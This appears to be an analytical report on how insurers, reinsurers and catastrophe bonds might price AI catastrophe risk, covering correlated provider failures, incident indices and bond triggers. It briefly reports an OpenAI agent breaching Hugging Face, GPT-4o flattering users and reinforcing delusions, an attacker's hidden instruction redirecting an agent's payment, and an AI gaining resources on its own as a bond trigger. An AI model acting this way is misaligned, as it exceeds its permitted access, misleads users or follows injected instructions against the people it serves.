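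Extinction is also hard to price. The three lowest severity levels in the table by Wisakanto and colleagues treat each death as equivalent to $10 million in damage. At that price, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion a year. The table's highest level starts at $400 trillion. With that figure, the same probability gives an expected cost of $400 million a year, which is 1/200 as much.

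If analysts treat the loss from a catastrophe as infinite, as some people would, its expected value is infinite at any probability above zero. They then can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-ten risk, or show that a safeguard has achieved anything. *Dark Speculation* assumes that the average loss is finite, and warns that a single scenario with a huge or infinite loss could outweigh all the benefits of AI. Carpenter's team doesn't want regulators to impose the strictest possible rules solely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends, and thinks any such scenario should include humanity's best response.

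The paper's model is also risk-neutral, so it treats any two risks with the same expected loss as equally bad. Under this model, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is as bad as an accident certain to kill 8,000, since both have an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse, because if it happened, nobody would survive to recover and no later generations would be born. The severity levels used by Wisakanto and colleagues don't capture this difference either, because they put extinction in the same level as a disaster that kills 500 million people and leaves about 94% of humanity alive.

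Reporting the probability of extinction separately, with the reasoning behind it, is therefore more informative than including it in an average loss. Decision-makers can still compare safeguards. If two safeguards cost the same and have no other effects, one that halves the chance of extinction is better than one that cuts it by a tenth, whatever value anyone puts on human survival. Experts would still have to estimate the two reductions, but they wouldn't have to agree on whether the original chance was 0.38% or 3%.

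## AI losses across insurers' portfolios

Insurers can't wait for a complete list of possible AI disasters, because many policies they have already sold might cover one. For example, a professional negligence policy may cover an accountant whose AI tool invents a figure, even if nobody was thinking of AI when the policy was written. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they have usually charged nothing for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that silent coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. That figure can only be rough, because many portfolio managers apparently have no data on their AI exposure.

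### Surveys and grids, but no rates

The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body in the London insurance market, asked 144 people, 94% of them underwriters, how plausible and how costly various AI losses would be. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, respondents saw the highest potential impact in professional indemnity, which covers bad professional advice. Cyber underwriters thought an AI malfunction could plausibly take down a client's systems, but that good risk management could limit the damage. Product recall seemed a low risk because manufacturers still make little use of AI. Injuries from self-driving vehicles seemed plausible, though respondents disagreed about how severe the claims would be. The association's David Powell called current concern moderate overall.

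The underwriters gave opinions about separate lines of business, which don't show what Lloyd's insurers would lose if one faulty model caused claims in several lines in the same month. The underwriters may also be too relaxed. Nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats this gap as a warning sign, but it is a weak one because the two surveys asked different questions about different companies.

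Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six "event families" for CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk.

| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer builds a model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
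| Automated decision failure | AI makes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million jury award after a fatal Tesla crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | A $25.6 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, using deepfakes |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or something it depends on, fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release |

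The paper contains no event rates or modelled losses, although its subtitle describes a framework for "quantifying" AI risk. No other company appears to have published an AI catastrophe model that includes them. CyberCube gives insurers a blank grid of the six families against 11 types of policy, in which they can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. Filling in the 66 cells would show an insurer which of its policies might cover a failure, but not how often the failure would happen.

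The families would also need clearer boundaries before anyone could estimate a rate for each. Laux and colleagues put a failure in the second family if a person acts on bad information, and in the third if the AI decides for itself. They place Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer about a refund that didn't exist, in the third, but by their own definition it seems to belong in the second. Analysts who sort the same incidents differently will get different rates.

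*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung and colleagues, compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in a larger grid. Insurers had taken a public position in 461 of the 1,430 cells. They claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of those 461 cells and excluded it in 20%, while their position was unclear in 28%. The researchers worked mainly from marketing material and regulatory filings, and they regard the 53% as an upper limit because a policy's wording can be narrower than its advertising. None of the products covers the combined losses that one AI provider's failure could cause across many insurers.

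A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products claim to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the incident record contains no cases of it. Only three claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This suggests that the number of products covering a threat is a poor guide to how often it occurs. It doesn't prove that insurers chose badly, because drift is easy to miss and seldom makes the news.

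### Ten claims a year, or a thousand at once

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, sharing an AI model can replace a steady ten failures a year with 1,000 failures in an occasional year. The table shows the worst years for four hypothetical portfolios of 1,000 policies, where each policy has a 1% chance of a claim per year.

| Cause of the claims | Average claims a year | 1-in-250-year claims | 1-in-1,000-year claims |
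|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy fails independently | 10 | 19 | 21 |
| All policies depend on one AI provider, which has a 1% chance of failing | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Policies divide equally among three providers, each with a separate 1% chance | 10 | 333 | 333 |
| Each policy has a 0.9% chance of failing alone, and a shared cause has a 0.1% chance of hitting all of them | 10 | 18 | 1,000 |

Suppose each claim costs $1 million, the insurer holds enough money to pay its 1-in-250-year claims, and investors want a 10% yearly return on the money held beyond the $10 million in expected claims. For the independent portfolio, the insurer must hold an extra $9 million, which costs $900,000 a year, so it can charge $10,900 per policy. For the portfolio that depends on one provider, it must hold an extra $990 million, which costs $99 million a year and raises the price to $109,000 per policy. The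 customers' expected losses are the same in both cases, but few would pay ten times as much for cover.

The last row of the table is more worrying because the usual measure doesn't capture the danger. A tenth of this portfolio's expected claims come from an event that would bring 1,000 claims at once, yet at the 1-in-250-year level the portfolio looks slightly safer than the independent one.

How much any real portfolio resembles these examples depends on which models its policyholders use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. But it also says that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on the same three providers, so the 80% is better evidence that use is heavily concentrated than of the exact share. An individual insurer's share could be higher or lower. Laux and colleagues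 point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. The use matters because a firm that relies on Claude to approve payments might not manage a week without it, while one that uses it to draft emails could.

AI losses on different policies can share a legal cause as well as a technical one. A single appeal court ruling that expands liability for AI errors could raise the cost of claims on thousands of policies, including claims for errors that have already happened. Spreading policies across several AI providers would not protect an insurer from such a ruling. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped cause the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

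### Comparing a provider failure with a storm

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues argue that the failure of a foundation model provider differs in two ways. A hurricane comes from outside the economy, and its damage rises with something measurable, such as wind speed. A provider's failure could begin with a security flaw, a regulator's order to withdraw a model, or an update that makes the model worse at one kind of question. The failure would affect every insurer whose customers rely on that model, and its severity has no obvious scale.

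They test the risk against six traditional conditions for insurability. In their view, it meets two, because failures happen at random and the insured firms don't control them. It partly meets a third, because insurers can partly assess the probability. It fails the other three, because losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover it.

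Hurricane losses aren't independent either, so lack of independence can't be the whole explanation. Reinsurers manage hurricane risk by also covering earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany, which are unrelated to Florida's weather. Spreading AI policies across countries doesn't help much if firms in all of them use the same model. It does help to insure firms that use different providers, but with only three large providers, the 1-in-250-year loss in the example above is still a third of the portfolio.

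The claim about severity fits wrong answers better than outages, whose size insurers can measure in hours of lost service. The claim that losses have no limit is true of the economy but not of an insurer, whose policies state the most it will pay. But an insurer with unclear policies may not know its limit. Suppose one insurer sells a client $10 million of AI cover, $20 million of cyber cover and $50 million of professional indemnity. If one failure triggered all three policies, the insurer could owe the client up to $80 million.

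CyberCube reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it after three days, and re-released it on 1 July after negotiations with the US government. CyberCube describes the withdrawal as the first time the government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model, and reports no insured losses from it. That is only mildly reassuring, because few firms could have come to depend on the model in three days. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be a more serious test.

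### Backup providers and fast repairs

Firms that use a failed model can avoid a claim if they have taken precautions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most developers of AI applications keep a backup ready with another provider, though it cites no data for this. Providers also run several families of models that fail in different ways. If 900 of the 1,000 firms in the example had a working backup, one provider's failure would cause 100 claims instead of 1,000.

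A backup AI provider that could serve one firm may not be able to serve every firm that switches to it at once. Suppose three providers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of all use (invented shares). If the largest fails, the other two need to handle 67% more traffic than usual. The providers may also share equipment, since three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. An insurer could test for these problems by asking the client to switch providers in a drill and asking the providers how much spare capacity they have. It would learn little about either problem by asking only whether the client has a second contract.

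Backups protect even less against wrong answers. A firm switches to its backup when it notices a fault, and it may not notice a wrong answer. The backup model may also make the same mistake. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks competition for high scores on the same benchmarks can make models more alike, which would increase the risk of shared failures.

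Fast repairs have a similar weakness, because they depend on someone noticing the fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that frequent rebuilding of AI systems lowers the risk of hidden flaws building up for years, as happened with toxic chemicals. It describes a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more agreeable. Users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change within a week. But the repair was quick because the fault was conspicuous. Suppose a bad update costs each of 1,000 firms $5,000 a day (again invented). If the provider reverses it in two days, the total is $10 million. If the update causes small errors in tax calculations that nobody notices for 60 days, the total is $300 million. Frequent updates also give developers more chances to introduce such an error.

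Leung and colleagues' argument is much stronger for unnoticed errors than for outages. An insurer could treat a long outage like a storm, because it has a measurable size and a known list of affected customers. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the broker's view that simultaneous failures across industries and countries are hard to model with existing approaches. Nobody appears to have published a better approach for errors that spread unnoticed.

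### Pricing without old claims

Even ordinary AI claims may be hard to price from past records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the technology changes too quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. Claims data can take another year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the increase is 64-fold. Insurers usually start with low limits on a new risk and expand cover once they have enough claims. With AI agents, they would always be basing prices on the previous year's agents.

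This is a reason to think that old data go out of date, but not an estimate of how fast the risk is growing, because losses don't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of tasks. Trout and the other contributors want insurers to rely more on tests of each client's AI system. In an invented example, a test finds that an agent makes a costly error in 2 of every 1,000 tasks. If the client will use it for 100,000 tasks a year, the insurer can expect about 200 such errors. Test results are more current than any claims record, and they would let insurers charge careful clients less. But Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and maintains a standard that requires such tests, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

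Tests also have the same limits here as in cybercrime. According to Insurance Business, Gallagher Re adds that insurers need to know whether failures will happen at the same time across a portfolio. In the example, an insurer might be able to afford 200 errors spread over the year. If the same flaw caused errors for every client on the same day, the insurer could face a catastrophic loss, even though the test result would be the same.

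### Are incidents becoming rarer?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also includes an index meant to show whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use. The index divides a measure of incidents by a measure of use, much as road safety statistics divide deaths by miles driven.

The incident measure averages four series: reports in a public incident database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage measure averages five, including the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini and business spending on model access, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist. By 2025, the incident measure had reached 3.77 and the usage measure 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, a fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of use.

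To check the result, the researchers recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, then without each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the one that excluded both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures. The researchers attribute the rise to missing data for 2023. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the disclosures provide little independent support for the decline.

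Dropping one series at a time can't reveal a bias that affects several of them. The researchers suspect that growing under-reporting has a large effect on the incident database, because AI failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. If incidents had really grown as fast as use, but the share that became public had fallen by 80%, the index would look the same as it does now. The measure of incidents also mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked, and a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. The measure of use is also distorted because some newer models process far more text for each answer.

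The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement. Still, the evidence is too weak to set premiums on the assumption that AI became five times safer in two years. The researchers call that finding directional, and it rests on only three yearly data points.

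Even if the 80% fall in the incident rate is real, an insurer with the same clients could face more claims. A client that uses AI 19 times as much, at a fifth of the previous rate, will have almost four times as many incidents. This supports the proposal in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that premiums should depend on how much AI a client uses.

The index does not measure the size of losses. The researchers see signs elsewhere that the worst cases are becoming more costly: the Air Canada refund in 2022, a solar company's claim in 2025 that false statements by Google's AI search had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and now lawsuits over deaths. But the largest loss on record tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if each one is no more dangerous than before. If losses followed a power law with a slope of 1, nearly four times as many incidents would typically make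 the largest loss nearly four times as large.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that modelling firms, universities and regulators write detailed catastrophe scenarios. Each would define the event, describe how losses spread, and give a probable maximum loss and a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss. As of July 2026, most of this had not been built. The proposal gives no method for estimating how often such events happen, and a 1-in-250-year loss cannot be calculated without one. Lloyd's gave inconsistent return periods for its payments scenario, which shows how easily a published figure can make a frequency seem known when nobody knows it.

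### Exclusions, limits and governments

Insurers without a model of these losses can protect themselves by covering less. Since January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard liability forms have been able to add wording from the data company Verisk that excludes claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion. Insurers that sell AI cover often exclude large outages at model providers and set limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues list one product with a limit of $25 million and another with a limit of $50 million.

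Exclusions protect an insurer whatever the probability of a disaster, which makes them attractive when nobody knows that probability. But they don't make a disaster less likely, and they leave the cost with the firms and people it harms. They can also be hard to enforce. If an AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the cause might be the provider's model, the client's settings or an attacker's hidden instruction. An insurer that excludes only the provider's failures needs detailed logs to show which of these caused the loss.

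Beyond some size, a government may be the only possible insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private companies will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above. It suggests a mutual in which AI developers insure one another and a government pays for losses beyond the mutual's means, similar to the arrangement for American nuclear plants. The government could demand security measures in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from secret tests of what models can do, which would provide information that no private underwriter has.

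A government promise to cover losses also gives firms less reason to be careful. Leung and colleagues rate this danger higher for a government scheme than for the five other arrangements they compare, and think such a scheme would need large deductibles. They expect it to be adopted last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. Before then, they expect firms to arrange second providers, or to demand that model providers compensate them for certain claims, since neither step needs new laws or a loss model.

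### How an AI catastrophe bond would pay

Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage.

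Everything depends on the trigger, the condition that releases the money. The proposal considers three types.

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Measurable event | For example, an AI system gains access to resources above a set threshold on its own | The event may happen without a disaster, or a disaster without the event |
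| Industry losses | Total losses from AI pass a set amount | One developer's investors may pay for another's carelessness |

The breach of Hugging Face shows how hard it is to choose a measurable event to trigger a bond. The breach was not a catastrophe, but it might have triggered a bond, depending on the threshold. A trigger based on hours of downtime would have excluded the breach, but it would also exclude harm from a model that gave dangerous advice without any downtime. An industry-loss trigger would require someone to decide which losses AI had caused, which is difficult even for ordinary fraud.

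The proposal is to combine triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would reduce mistaken payments but bring back the delay. Leung and colleagues think no AI catastrophe bond exists yet because there is no accepted trigger.

The amount of cover would be small at first. AI Frontiers assumes that five developers might each pay $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of a $50 billion disaster.

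### What a bond's price would reveal

If investors bought such bonds, their price might seem to supply the missing probability. AI Frontiers calculates the yearly coupon c from the expected loss p, as a share of the investors' money, and a risk multiple m, which reflects how much extra they want for taking the risk:

c = p × (1 + m).

It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. The 2% is not based on a loss record or a model.

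Estimating the expected loss from an actual AI bond's coupon would require knowing the multiple, which is the coupon minus the expected loss, divided by the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. With a coupon of 12%, a multiple of 5 implies an expected loss of 2% a year, and a multiple of 2 implies 4%. That range is narrow enough to be useful for hurricane bonds, but AI bonds would probably behave differently, because the multiple tends to be higher for unfamiliar risks. If investors wanted a multiple of 11, the same coupon would imply an expected loss of only 1%.

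There is also reason to expect a high multiple because an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, whereas hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Investors would lose on the bond just when they were losing elsewhere, so they would want a higher coupon even if they thought a disaster no more likely. The nuclear insurers' minimum premium caused a similar problem, since insurers could charge it even if they believed accidents were far rarer than it implied.

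AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers for the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand the trigger or suspected that the developer knew more about its models than they did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises this last problem and concludes that bonds can't replace risk assessment. Investors would still need a reason to believe that the risk was, for example, 2% rather than 0.2%.

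Differences between prices could be more informative than the prices themselves. Suppose two developers issued bonds with identical triggers, one with a coupon of 10% and the other with 15%. If investors applied the same multiple to both, they would be treating the second developer as 1.5 times as risky, whatever the multiple was. However, the proposal would set part of each coupon using an index of the developer's safety practices, so only the rest of the difference would reflect investors' own judgement.

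Investors would be slow to correct a wrong price from experience. If five bonds were outstanding for ten years, each with an independent 2% chance of paying out each year, there would be a 36% chance that none did. With a 4% yearly chance, it would still be 13%. The price also wouldn't reflect how large a disaster might be, because investors can't lose more than they put in. Those holding a $500 million bond would lose the same amount whether the damage came to $1 billion or $5 trillion.
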